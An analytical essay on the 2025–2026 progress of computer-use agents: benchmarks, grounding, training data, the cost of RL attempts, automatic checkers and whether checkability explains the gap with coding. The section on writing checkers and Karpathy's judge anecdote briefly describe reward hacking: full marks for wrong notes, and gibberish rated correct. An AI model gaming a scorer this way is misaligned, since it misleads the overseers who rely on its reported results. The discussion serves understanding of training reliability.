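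The Remote Labor Index is closer to a real labour market. It gives agents projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the 21% it lists for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Because the score depends on the finished work, an agent can use a graphical program or write code, whichever gives the better result. The rise shows that agents became much better at completing whole projects, but not how much of the improvement came from better computer use.

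The index also counts a project as a success only if the whole result is acceptable, so its 41.3% is more like a strict completion rate than a partial score. This suggests that the best agents of late 2026 could do some freelance projects to a professional standard, but that clients would have been dissatisfied with their work on most projects.

Epoch AI ran a more demanding test of whether AI could do its employees' work. In February, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his tasks, and it failed all of them. In a larger trial in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements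 on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

In November, Epoch AI tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which led Epoch AI's general index of AI capability. An agent can produce a chart or a short article with code and text files, without clicking through a graphical interface, so the shortfall is mostly evidence about the quality of the work. This evidence comes from a small set of tasks at one research organization, where the people who set the standard also do the job.

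## Why was computer use harder to train than coding?

In June 2025, Patel expected slow progress in computer use because developers had no large store of recorded computer use to train on, and each practice attempt was long, expensive and rewarded only at the end. Other researchers pointed to inaccurate clicking, the difficulty of scoring desktop work automatically, and the messiness of software. Some of these obstacles proved much easier to overcome than others.

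### Finding the right place to click

The OSWorld team found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of the failures it examined in 2024. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested this skill separately in *ScreenSpot-Pro*. They asked people with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB to take screenshots during their normal work and mark the button or menu that an instruction referred to. The benchmark has 1,581 instructions, and the average target covers 0.07% of the screen. The early model QwenVL worked with images of 448 by 448 pixels, in which such a target would be about 12 pixels wide. The best model at the benchmark's release chose a point inside the target 18.9% of the time.

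Li and colleagues raised that score to 48.1% without further training. GPT-4o predicted which part of the window probably contained the target, and the original model then searched only that part of the image. For example, GPT-4o might predict that a "new" button would be near a "delete" button. Much of the early weakness therefore came from searching a large, crowded image all at once.

Later systems also needed less data than competing ones. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reports a score of 52.8% after training on 18,500 examples, while some competing methods used about ten million. This comparison slightly overstates the savings, because the researchers started with a model that other developers had already trained on interfaces. When they started with a general model, their method still added 11.9 percentage points.

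In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools, compared with 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that missed 7.3% of its clicks would fail most 30-step tasks, but ordinary buttons are usually much larger than the targets in this test, and an agent can often click again.

Agents struggled with more than grounding (finding the right place on the screen to click). METR noted in 2025 that they also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the page's structure instead of a screenshot. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra missed about two thirds fewer targets than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of credit it failed to earn on OSWorld 2.0 fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. Grounding was probably the main obstacle for agents that worked from screenshots in 2024, but by late 2026 it seems to have been a minor one on long tasks.

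### What to train on

Language models learn to program from an enormous quantity of published code, much of it accompanied by comments and discussion. No comparable collection shows people working through menus and forms. Patel quoted the startup Mechanize, which asked readers to imagine training GPT-4 with enough computing power but only the text available in 1980. There would have been far too little text. Yu Su of Ohio State University made the related point in *Computer Use* (2025) that the internet preserves a finished research paper, but not the searching, drafting and correcting that produced it.

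Patel also suggested two ways around the shortage. Models might already have learned from text how interfaces generally work, or they might write millions of toy interfaces to practise on. He doubted that either would be enough, but both ideas turned out to be useful.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) began *OpenCUA* by recording annotators on their own computers, using a program that ran in the background and captured the screen, mouse and keyboard. The dataset covers 22,625 tasks in more than 140 applications and 190 websites, with an average of 18.6 steps per task.

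Raw recordings need a lot of processing. One task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard events, which software has to merge into single actions such as a drag or a typed phrase. Each action also needs a matching screenshot. Wang and colleagues used the last distinct image from before the pointer began to move, because by the moment of the click the pointer is already on the button and shows the model where to click.

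Even after this processing, a model trained directly on about 27,000 recordings completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The recordings showed what people had clicked but not why, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the reasoning for each step, including what the previous action had changed and whether it had been a mistake. Their largest model, trained on the expanded data, completed 45.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4. Model size and other training changes probably contributed to the improvement, but the researchers' tests indicated that the added reasoning was an important cause.

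Patel was therefore right that recordings were scarce, and the model learned very little from raw ones. But once a general-purpose model had added explanations, tens of thousands of recordings were enough to train a competitive agent for short tasks. This fits his suggestion that existing models had already learned a good deal about interfaces.

Agents can also produce their own experience. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that practised in sandboxes, isolated computers where mistakes do no harm, and was trained by reinforcement learning over many steps. The agent also scored 68.7% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects. The same training methods evidently worked for both computer use and coding, although Patel had called computer use "a totally different modality".

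Models now build practice tasks too. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) cite projects that generate working websites with built-in tests or rebuild phone apps as simple web pages. Their own system generated 1,000 tasks for 33 real desktop applications, along with files and scoring programs. They tested existing agents on these tasks.

| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer, strict completion | OpenComputer, partial score |
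|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 76.6% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 27.8% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 31.7% |

EvoCUA-8B, which was trained on synthetic experience, scored 35 points lower on the new tasks than on OSWorld-Verified. Qwen-3.5-9B, a general model of about the same size, fell by 34 points, so the drop may reflect small models' difficulty with unfamiliar programs rather than a problem with synthetic training. GPT-5.4 lost less than seven points, which suggests that the leading models had learned skills that apply beyond one benchmark.

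### The cost of each attempt

Patel pointed out that an agent learning a two-hour task must work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. If a coding exercise takes two minutes to attempt and test, and a desktop task takes two hours, one machine can run 720 attempts a day at the coding exercise but only 12 at the desktop task.

Each attempt at the desktop task may also teach the model less. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail result supplies on average

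*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is greatest at 50%, when the result is hardest to predict. The table assumes that the model passes half of its coding exercises but only 2% of its desktop tasks.

| | Coding exercise | Desktop task |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 2 minutes | 2 hours |
| Attempts per machine per day | 720 | 12 |
| Success rate | 50% | 2% |
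| Information per result | 1 bit | 0.14 bits |
| Information per machine per day | 720 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Groups of eight attempts with both successes and failures | 99% | 15% |

In this example, the coding exercises supply about 420 times as much information per day. The length of the attempts accounts for a factor of 60, and the low success rate for a factor of seven. The last row matters because GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored above the group's average, so the model learns nothing if all eight attempts fail.

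A success also does not show which steps contributed to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 20.8 seconds per step in Wei and colleagues' tests, so a two-hour attempt would contain about 346 steps but receive a single score. By default, the OpenCUA models use three screenshots at each step, because more would lengthen the input and slow down training. Even so, they would process more than 1,000 images over 346 steps.

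Agents take longer to do the same task through a graphical interface than with typed commands. On 343 tasks that an agent could complete either way, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 622 seconds per task through the interface and 141 seconds with commands. It succeeded slightly more often through the interface (73.0% against 67.2%), but a developer could have run more than four attempts with commands in the time one attempt took through the interface.

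Running many machines at once helps, but it cannot shorten a single attempt. If training takes 200 rounds and each round must wait for the one before, it lasts almost 17 days with two-hour attempts and less than seven hours with two-minute attempts.

Partial credit makes the reward less sparse. Qwen-3.5-9B completed 7.8% of the OpenComputer tasks but earned a partial-credit score of 31.7%, so it could learn something from many of its failures. However, an agent may learn to pick up credit for the easy parts of a task and neglect the requirement that matters most to the user.

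Starting with a capable model helps more. Karpathy's early agent at OpenAI clicked at random and almost never earned a reward. OpenAI later codenamed the computer-use part of ChatGPT agent "World of Bits 2", after that line of work, but built it on a pretrained model. Issa Fulford, a member of the team, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities* that before reinforcement learning begins, "the model must be good enough to achieve a basic completion of tasks". This is because, by the arithmetic above, a model with a 0.1% success rate would fail every attempt in more than 99% of groups of eight.

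Agents have also become faster. At GPT-6 Astra's pace of about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, a machine could run 36 attempts a day instead of 12. Long attempts are still expensive, but each improvement in speed or success rate makes further training cheaper.

Patel also expected the engineering to be slow. He wrote that it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, even though the idea behind o1 looked simple in hindsight, and that computer use seemed a much harder problem. Nine months later, GPT-5.4 passed the human score on OSWorld. That was faster than his comparison suggested, but he was discussing week-long projects, so success on OSWorld's two-minute tasks does not prove him wrong.

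### Writing an automatic checker

Programmers write unit tests for their own purposes, so developers of coding models started with many tests that could score a model's work automatically. Desktop tasks rarely come with anything similar. The OSWorld team spent 1,800 hours on its tasks, more than four hours for each one.

OpenComputer automates most of this. For each application, an AI agent first lists what a program can inspect, such as saved files, settings or the database where a browser keeps its history. It then writes short commands to look these up and tests them on cases that should pass and cases that should fail. A task generator proposes realistic requests without seeing the available checks, so that the requests are not skewed towards whatever is easiest to score. If a request needs a check that does not exist, the agent writes one.

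One task is to calculate sales commissions in a spreadsheet, with a rate of 10% on monthly sales above 20,000, 8% on sales of at least 10,000, and 5% on anything lower. The checker reads the workbook instead of a screenshot. It looks for the bold headings, confirms that cell D2 contains an IF formula with the right result, and tests the copied formulas on examples of low, middle and high sales. Tasks average about seven checks, and the reward is the share that pass.

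An agent can earn a reward for bad work if the checker doesn't test for the flaw. In another task, the agent must arrange a short piano piece for four instruments, with exact notes for the viola and cello. The checks that Wei and colleagues list require at least 52 notes but do not compare their pitches. If no other check compared them, an agent could enter 52 wrong notes and receive full marks. Reinforcement learning would then make the agent more likely to do it again.

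Checkers can also fail correct work. Kimi K2.6 once imported three pictures into the photo program darktable, tagged them and gave them star ratings, as instructed. The checker looked for the tags in a database file where darktable no longer stored them, got an error, and failed the model on four of the ten criteria. Training on that result would have penalized the model for doing the task correctly.

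To find such faults, Wei and colleagues had a language model judge the same attempts as the checkers and investigated the disagreements. The two methods disagreed on 159 of 450 trial tasks. The checker was wrong in 76 of these cases, and an automatic repair process fixed 68 of them. On a separate set of 120 attempts, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with human judges from 85% to 94%. Some errors probably remain, because the comparison cannot reveal a fault that misleads both methods in the same way.

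The language model was less reliable as a judge on its own. It agreed with people on 95 of the 120 attempts, while the repaired checkers agreed with them on 113. The model worked mainly from screenshots, in which small errors are easy to miss. In one spreadsheet, an agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell when the task required two adjacent cells. The sheet looked roughly right, but a program that reads the cells can detect the mistake.

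Some desktop work is hard to check this way. Wei and colleagues left 17 generated tasks out of their benchmark because the tasks needed visual judgment, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. A collection of fully checkable tasks will therefore contain too little layout and design work, which is common in offices.

### Moravec's paradox on the desktop

Su compared the gap between coding and computer use to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy can be very hard for machines. Early AI programs proved theorems and beat strong amateurs at checkers. In 1966, an MIT laboratory gave undergraduates a summer project that seemed easier, writing a program to describe the objects in an image. Programs could not do this well until roughly five decades later.

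The usual explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while symbolic reasoning is much more recent. Sight and movement work largely without conscious thought, so programmers cannot easily write down how these skills work. This explanation only partly fits computer use, because people learn to use software within a lifetime, though they draw on older abilities such as vision.

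Su's account of the software itself is more convincing. He describes a graphical interface as "a lossy rendering of a hidden program", whose rules the agent must infer from what appears on the screen. Programming languages have published rules, but each website's developers make their own. A GitHub issue is called a ticket in Jira and a card in Trello. One shop requires customers to log in before entering an address, while another takes payment first and creates the account afterwards.

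Agents also lack knowledge that users take for granted, such as which brands they buy or whose approval a purchase needs. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) gives an example from Calendar Gym, a practice environment for scheduling meetings. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the request gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when it described the same calendars in ordinary language. The meetings were no harder to schedule in the second case, and better clicking would not have closed the gap.

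Su thought that agents might "kind of work" for years without becoming truly autonomous. They improved faster than he suggested on short tasks, but his account has been more accurate for long ones. The agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 did worst when they had to infer facts that the instructions left out, which is the difficulty he described.

### Turning office work into training tasks

By 2026, developers were spending much of their effort on creating suitable practice for their agents. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a largely automated cycle for training an agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. The system generates tasks, trains the agent on them, analyses its failures and generates new tasks aimed at those weaknesses. The team also trains the agent in real environments, which bears on Su's earlier question of whether skills learned in sandboxes would carry over to the real world.

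The tools have also spread beyond the largest laboratories. OpenEnv, the software behind the Agentic AI Foundation's example, gives developers a common format for packaging a task and its feedback so that others can train models on it. In November, NVIDIA (2026) published a short tutorial on training one of its models for a single browser workflow.

General-purpose tools do not supply knowledge of how a particular profession works. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes an attempt to get that knowledge from the companies that make professional software. OpenAI and a few partners identify difficult, valuable tasks and turn them into problems for training and testing OpenAI's models. The first partner is Ironclad, which makes software that companies use to manage contracts. OpenAI wants its agents to understand a company's business rules, carry out multi-step workflows,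 and check that the result meets the original requirements.

In a hypothetical example, a sales manager asks the agent to renew a customer's contract at last year's price plus 4%. Company policy requires the legal department to approve any contract with a liability limit above $1 million, but the manager does not mention this. To convert this request into a training task, developers need a starting state and a set of checks as well as the request itself. The starting state would include last year's contract, the approved templates and the policy, all for an invented company. The checks would confirm that the agent used the new price and the correct template, obtained legal approval before sending the contract, and left other customers' records alone.

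The manager's request is easy to write, and a model can invent the documents. The checks are harder to write because someone has to know that sending the contract too early is a serious mistake, while an unusual file name may not matter. A contracting company has seen many such cases and can identify the important rules. Its help therefore provides more realistic tasks and makes the scoring more reliable, but does little to reduce the cost of long attempts.

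The partnership also shows how much preparation this approach can require. Patel made a related objection in December 2025, that people need no special training for each program. The more an agent trained on contracts also improves at other office work, the weaker that objection is.

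## Does the gap show that reasoning models improve only where results are easy to check?

A shortage of automatic scorers probably held computer use back, but the record through 2026 does not show that reasoning models improve only where results are easy to check. These models learned mathematics and programming by practising on problems that a program could mark. In 2025 they were still poor at operating ordinary software, and some sceptics of short AGI timelines suspected that this kind of training would not work where results were harder to check. But other obstacles also held computer use back, and by 2026 some of the best models did well in software that was new to them.

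### The argument in steps

The sceptical inference has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasoning models improved most at tasks whose results a program can check.
2. They improved less at computer use.
3. Computer use lagged because its results are harder to check.
4. Most economically valuable work resembles computer use in this respect.
5. The gains will therefore not spread quickly to most work.

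Patel, Karpathy and the researcher Ege Erdil each defended parts of this argument in 2025, but none of them relied on checkability alone.

In his December essay, Patel describes current training as practice on verifiable outcomes and doubts that it will produce a worker who learns on the job. Yet his main example is a task with checkable answers, and the obstacle he describes is the number of separate skills in a job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objected that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task.

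In his October interview with Patel, Karpathy said coding leads mainly because code is text, which language models handle best, and because programmers had already built tools that an agent can use. When an agent edits a program, existing software shows the old and new versions side by side. Slides are visual and spatial, and Karpathy knew of no equivalent tool for showing an agent's changes to them.

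Erdil had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, he said that computer-use systems "can't even book a flight properly". He expected them to do so by the end of the year, but thought this would have little economic effect because even travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking flights. Besiroglu attributed the uneven progress to Moravec's paradox.

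In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) used the same paradox to predict that AI would become slower and more expensive as it took on long, visual and independent work. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the kind of tasks OpenAI's research agent does. His median forecast for automating all remote work was about 20 years.

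The people who build training tasks give the most direct support for the third premise. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *CUA-GYM* that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards brought breakthroughs in mathematics and software engineering but ran into a bottleneck in computer use. The lead author, Wang (2026), adds in *We Spent a Year Building Verifiable Training Tasks for GUI Agents* that checkable data for graphical interfaces are hard to build in ways that have no good parallel in programming.

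### Was checkability the cause?

A result can be hard to check because no program can score it, or because nobody has written the program yet. The first reason doesn't apply to a wide range of desktop work, since scripts have scored every task in OSWorld since 2024, when the best agent completed 12% of them.

OSWorld has only 369 tasks, far too few for a training set, so scorers may still be in short supply. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. The third premise is therefore most plausible as a claim that scorers are scarce, but this version gives less support to the conclusion because developers can overcome a shortage with money and engineering.

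AI agents have already made practice software much cheaper to build. In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design, program and repair 182 desktop applications, including mail programs, video players and spreadsheet editors. In a sample of 20, each application took about four hours and cost $71 on average. At that price, the whole collection would cost about $13,000, not counting the practice tasks or the training.

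A second language model could grade work that no program can check, but Karpathy warned that reinforcement learning tends to produce models that exploit such a judge. He recalled a model whose math scores suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", yet the judge rated them as certainly correct. He thought developers might train against such a judge for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

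Combining a program that verifies the result with a judge that rates every step may be safer than using either alone. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a set of practice environments released in July 2026, uses both in its reward. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the score on held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%.

Patel objected to Karpathy's explanation too, because models were also disappointing at text-only work such as rewriting transcripts. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried examples, fine-tuning and many other methods to get models to write good flashcards, and was never satisfied. Karpathy agreed that not all text is easy and suggested that code has more structure than prose.

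| | A program can score the result | Someone has to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Programming: rapid progress | Flashcards and transcripts: disappointing results |
| Graphical interface | OSWorld tasks: far below people until mid-2025 | Slides: "much harder", according to Karpathy |

Easily checked results and a text format probably both helped, since programming had both advantages and was the only task that stood out in 2025. Agents were worse at OSWorld tasks, even though those are also easy to check, and models didn't write good flashcards, even though those are also text. However, these are a few people's impressions, and programming also had far more training data than any other task in the table.

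Other evidence counts against checkability as the only cause of the gap. OpenCUA's developers trained a model to imitate recorded work, without reinforcement learning, and it matched Claude Sonnet 4 on OSWorld-Verified. *ComputerRL*, which describes a system for running thousands of virtual desktops at once, attributes much of the difficulty to slow and unstable environments. Agents still fail most tasks in Zapier's AutomationBench, although programs check every result and no task requires a screen.

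### What a clean test would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of checkability, researchers would train copies of one model on the same office tasks, with the same number of attempts and computing budget. One copy would receive a program's score after each attempt, and another would receive only a language model's assessment. The researchers would repeat the experiment with an API in place of the screen. People would then grade all the copies on new tasks, including some that no program can score.

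If the copies trained on program scores beat the others by a similar margin with and without a screen, checkability would be the likely cause of the gap. If all the copies did much better without the screen, perception would be a more likely cause. Every copy gets the same number of attempts, so the time and money each attempt takes wouldn't affect the comparison. If the choice of reward then made little difference, that would suggest coding had pulled ahead mainly because practicing it takes little time and money.

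Existing studies cover parts of this design. Wei and colleagues held the tasks and scoring programs fixed and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better through the graphical interface than with typed commands. So by May 2026 the screen was not the main obstacle for that model on those tasks. The result is weak evidence about 2024, when agents missed many of their clicks.

*Echoverse* also reports that after researchers repaired one training environment, the score of the model trained in it rose from 16.2% to 38.5%. Poor training environments can evidently hold a model back a great deal, but a repair may change the software and its data as well as the scoring, so better scoring may not explain the whole gain.

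### How much work resembles computer use?

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what kind of resemblance matters. Karpathy guessed that people could do 10 to 20% of the economy's work from home on a computer. Erdil cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. By either figure, less than half of all work is done mainly on a screen, though that work is still worth trillions of dollars.

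On-screen tasks also vary in how easily their results can be checked. A program can compare a ledger with a bank statement, but it cannot tell whether slides will persuade a client, and the same job may include both tasks. The premise that on-screen work is hard to check is more convincing for whole jobs than for tasks, since most jobs probably include some work that no program can score.

Karpathy gave the example of radiology, where computer vision had become very good at recognizing what radiologists look for. Yet the profession was still growing, because the job also involves patients and many other duties. He expected AI to make faster progress in call centres, where calls are short and similar. Even there, he imagined AI handling perhaps 80% of the calls while people took the rest and supervised.

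### Patel's argument from training environments

One argument in Patel's December essay does not depend on the third premise. AI companies were paying many suppliers for RL environments used to train models to navigate a browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He takes the spending as a sign that the companies expect models to keep generalizing poorly.

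He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to expert systems, an older kind of AI in which programmers encoded specialists' reasoning by hand. Companies now pay specialists for worked examples instead. Millidge moved his forecast slightly later because models seemed to need so many of these examples.

Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that an automated researcher would not need to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so companies that teach models to make them must expect to need that skill itself.

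The second reply is that teaching a model a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but argues that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to a company or situation.

This concession makes the argument much weaker for computer use. Even a model that learned as well as a person would be more useful if it already knew Excel on its first day, and its developer would have to teach it only once. Practice applications cost about $71 each, so a small improvement could justify the expense. Spending on browser and spreadsheet environments is therefore weak evidence that models generalize poorly. Heavy spending to teach models the procedures of individual employers would be stronger evidence, because few users share those procedures.

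#### Could varied practice produce general skill?

Barnett and his two co-founders agreed with Patel that models trained by reinforcement learning in 2025 generalized poorly, but they predicted that training in thousands of different environments would fix this. They expected a change like the one that came with GPT-3. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model separately for each task. GPT-3, trained on a huge range of text, could pick up many tasks from a few examples.

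The founders also estimated how much practice this would take. At five minutes per problem, a person would need about six years of continuous work to solve the mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1. Raising the computing power used for reinforcement learning a thousandfold, to about the level of a leading model's pretraining, would require tasks that would take a person roughly 6,000 years. The founders propose to get many of these tasks by having models rebuild existing programs from detailed specifications, so that the results can be checked against the originals.

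A thousandfold increase in computing power might not be enough. Patel cites an estimate by Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to deliver a gain comparable to one GPT generation. If gains grow with the logarithm of computing power, a thousandfold increase would deliver only half that gain, because log 1,000 / log 1,000,000 = 0.5. But Ord worked from benchmark charts for OpenAI's early reasoning models, so his estimate does not directly measure the benefit of more varied practice.

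Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that adding tasks within the same environments leaves agents brittle when an interface changes, and that developers should vary the environments' rules instead.

Mechanize sells RL environments to AI companies, so its founders gain if those companies believe more environments will help. Patel has invested in Mechanize, so his criticism of such environments goes against his own financial interest, which makes it more credible.

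#### Could narrow training be enough?

Companies might also automate a great deal of work one skill at a time, even if training agents in one skill does not improve their others. The Decoder reports that Mechanize's founders expect simulated offices with email, Slack and browsers will eventually be enough to train agents for any computer-based job. But they doubt that training agents to rebuild software would alone produce competent managers or planners.

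Patel replies that no fixed set of skills covers even one job, because people do a hundred things a day that require judgment and local knowledge. Karpathy's call centre example suggests that both views could be right, because AI could take over most of the calls without being able to do any worker's whole job.

Agents may also be able to train themselves after deployment. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a method in which agents practise in changed software, such as an updated program or a new platform, without human data. If such methods become cheap and reliable, a company would not have to build a training process for every small task. The agent would still need many practice attempts to learn what a person might learn from one explanation.

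### Two explanations for the gains of 2026

The rapid rise in OSWorld scores may mean that general reasoning skill spread to computer use as models improved. It may instead mean that AI companies built enough scored practice tasks to make results in computer use easy to check, as they are in coding, in which case the next domain will require the same effort.

A 2025 forum comment, *There are no new ideas only new datasets*, made a prediction close to the second explanation. The commenter imagined a training set of 150,000 games from the online store Steam, each with a simple test of whether the AI had won, and expected reinforcement learning on enough visual tasks of this kind to produce a sudden leap in computer use.

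OpenAI's jump on OSWorld-Verified between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 resembles such a leap, but the best score across all companies rose much more steadily. OSWorld scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the explanations lead to different predictions about other evidence.

| Evidence | If general skill spread | If companies added one more scored domain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar software | Agents do nearly as well as in familiar programs | Agents do much worse |
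| Tasks with no automatic scorer | Results improve along with scored tasks | Results lag behind |
| A new benchmark of similar difficulty | Scores stay about the same | Scores drop sharply |

### What happens in unfamiliar software?

Small open models scored far lower on OpenComputer's tasks than on OSWorld-Verified, while GPT-5.4 scored only slightly lower. Qwen-3.5-27B, a larger open model, also dropped, from 56.2% to 32.3%. Wei and colleagues conclude that several open models have limited ability to generalize beyond the benchmarks developers usually report.

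But a low score on a new benchmark can have other causes. Gemini 3 Flash completed only 16.4% of OpenComputer's tasks, but it had no built-in desktop actions in that test, and the researchers had to prompt it to write commands in another model's format. In SoftwareGym's new applications, it solved 69.2% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. The tasks differ, but the unfamiliar command format could explain much of the gap.

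Jin and colleagues tested many models on 244 OSWorld tasks and on 120 tasks in newly made applications. The scores below are the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | OSWorld | New applications | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 74.2% | +0.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | 62.5% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 70.8% | −8.3 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 79.5% | 60.0% | −19.5 |
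| Qwen3.7-Plus | 67.6% | 38.3% | −29.3 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 67.6% | 35.0% | −32.6 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 56.6% | 19.2% | −37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.4% | 25.8% | −15.6 |

EvoCUA-8B, a specialized computer-use model, beat the general model Qwen3.5-9B by 15 points on OSWorld but trailed it by almost seven points in the new applications, so its advantage apparently depended on familiar software. The open-weights model Kimi K2.5 lost only a point, while the closed model Seed 2.1 Pro lost almost 20, so the size of the drop does not depend simply on whether a model is open or closed.

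GPT-5.4's steady score fits the view that skills had generalized, at least in the strongest models. GPT-5.5 agents designed the new applications, so OpenAI's models may have found them easier to use, but that would not explain why Kimi K2.5's score also held steady. The applications were new versions of ordinary software, such as mail and slide programs, so the test is weaker evidence about entirely unfamiliar work.

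#### Practice in one set of programs, tested in another

Jin and colleagues also tested transfer by training Qwen3.5-9B on recorded attempts from different software while keeping the model and the tests the same.

| Software used for practice | OSWorld | New applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| OSWorld's programs | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| SoftwareGym's applications | 57.0% | 40.0% |
| Both | 58.6% | 47.5% |

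Training in OSWorld's own programs raised the OSWorld score by 20.1 points. Training in SoftwareGym's applications raised it by 15.6 points, more than three quarters as much, although the model had not trained on any OSWorld software. On tasks in SoftwareGym's applications, training in OSWorld's programs produced about half the gain that training in SoftwareGym's applications did. There were only 120 of these tasks, so chance could account for part of that difference.

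These results partly support both explanations. Models seem to need practice designed for computer use, but much of what they learn from it carries over to other programs. The experiment trained one small model by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so it does not show how far the leading models' skills carry over.

*Echoverse* provides similar evidence from the web. Ten of its twelve practice environments imitate whole domains of work, and the other two drill a single type of control, such as date pickers. The resulting skills transferred to live websites and to families of controls that the researchers had kept out of training.

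*Corecraft* tests whether skills learned in one simulated customer-support business transfer to other tasks. Training there raised GLM 4.6's pass rate on new support tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its scores on two outside tests of tool use also rose, but by smaller amounts (4.5% and 7.4%).

#### Learning a new rule without training

Patel's biologist needs an assistant that can learn how her lab does things. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of this learning. They invented arbitrary rules for 110 computer tasks, such as which items to select or how to format a message, and taught models each rule through a text description or a video demonstration. Without the rules, the three models they checked completed at most 8% of a sample of the tasks.

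With a written rule, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 82% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 76%. The researchers also moved a sample of 37 tasks to a different application with its own layout and navigation. Averaged over both models and both forms of instruction, the success rate fell from 75% to about 74%. These agents could learn a local convention from an explanation or a demonstration and apply it in another program without new training.

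Weaker models often copied what they saw. The four weaker models succeeded 85% of the time when the task exactly matched the demonstration video, but 46% of the time when the researchers changed the details. The two leading models stayed above 85%. A test that only repeats the demonstration would therefore make weak models look much better at learning than they are.

Even GPT-6 Astra did not apply the rules reliably. Each task had three versions, each with a different rule. In a sample of 37 tasks taught by video, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 49% to 76%, depending on the rule, but it succeeded under all three rules on only 38%. It answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about the rules correctly but completed 58% of the matching tasks.

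Erdil had described the same weakness in 2025. He said Claude could give good advice to someone lost in the video game *Pokémon Red*, but got stuck in one cave for 48 hours when it played.

Liu and colleagues give agents strong evidence of a rule and test them straight away. A new employee also has to notice unstated rules and remember them for months, which is closer to what Patel means by learning on the job.

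### Did work without a scorer improve too?

Benchmarks are least informative about the work central to the sceptics' argument. Developers who rely on automatic scoring have to leave out tasks their programs cannot check, as Wei and colleagues did. An agent could therefore improve on every such benchmark without getting better at work that requires human judgment.

The Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance projects, is an important exception. Its best score has risen sharply, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models improve only where a program can score the result. Practice on automatically scored programming tasks may have helped with many of the projects, but that would mean its benefits extended beyond those tasks.

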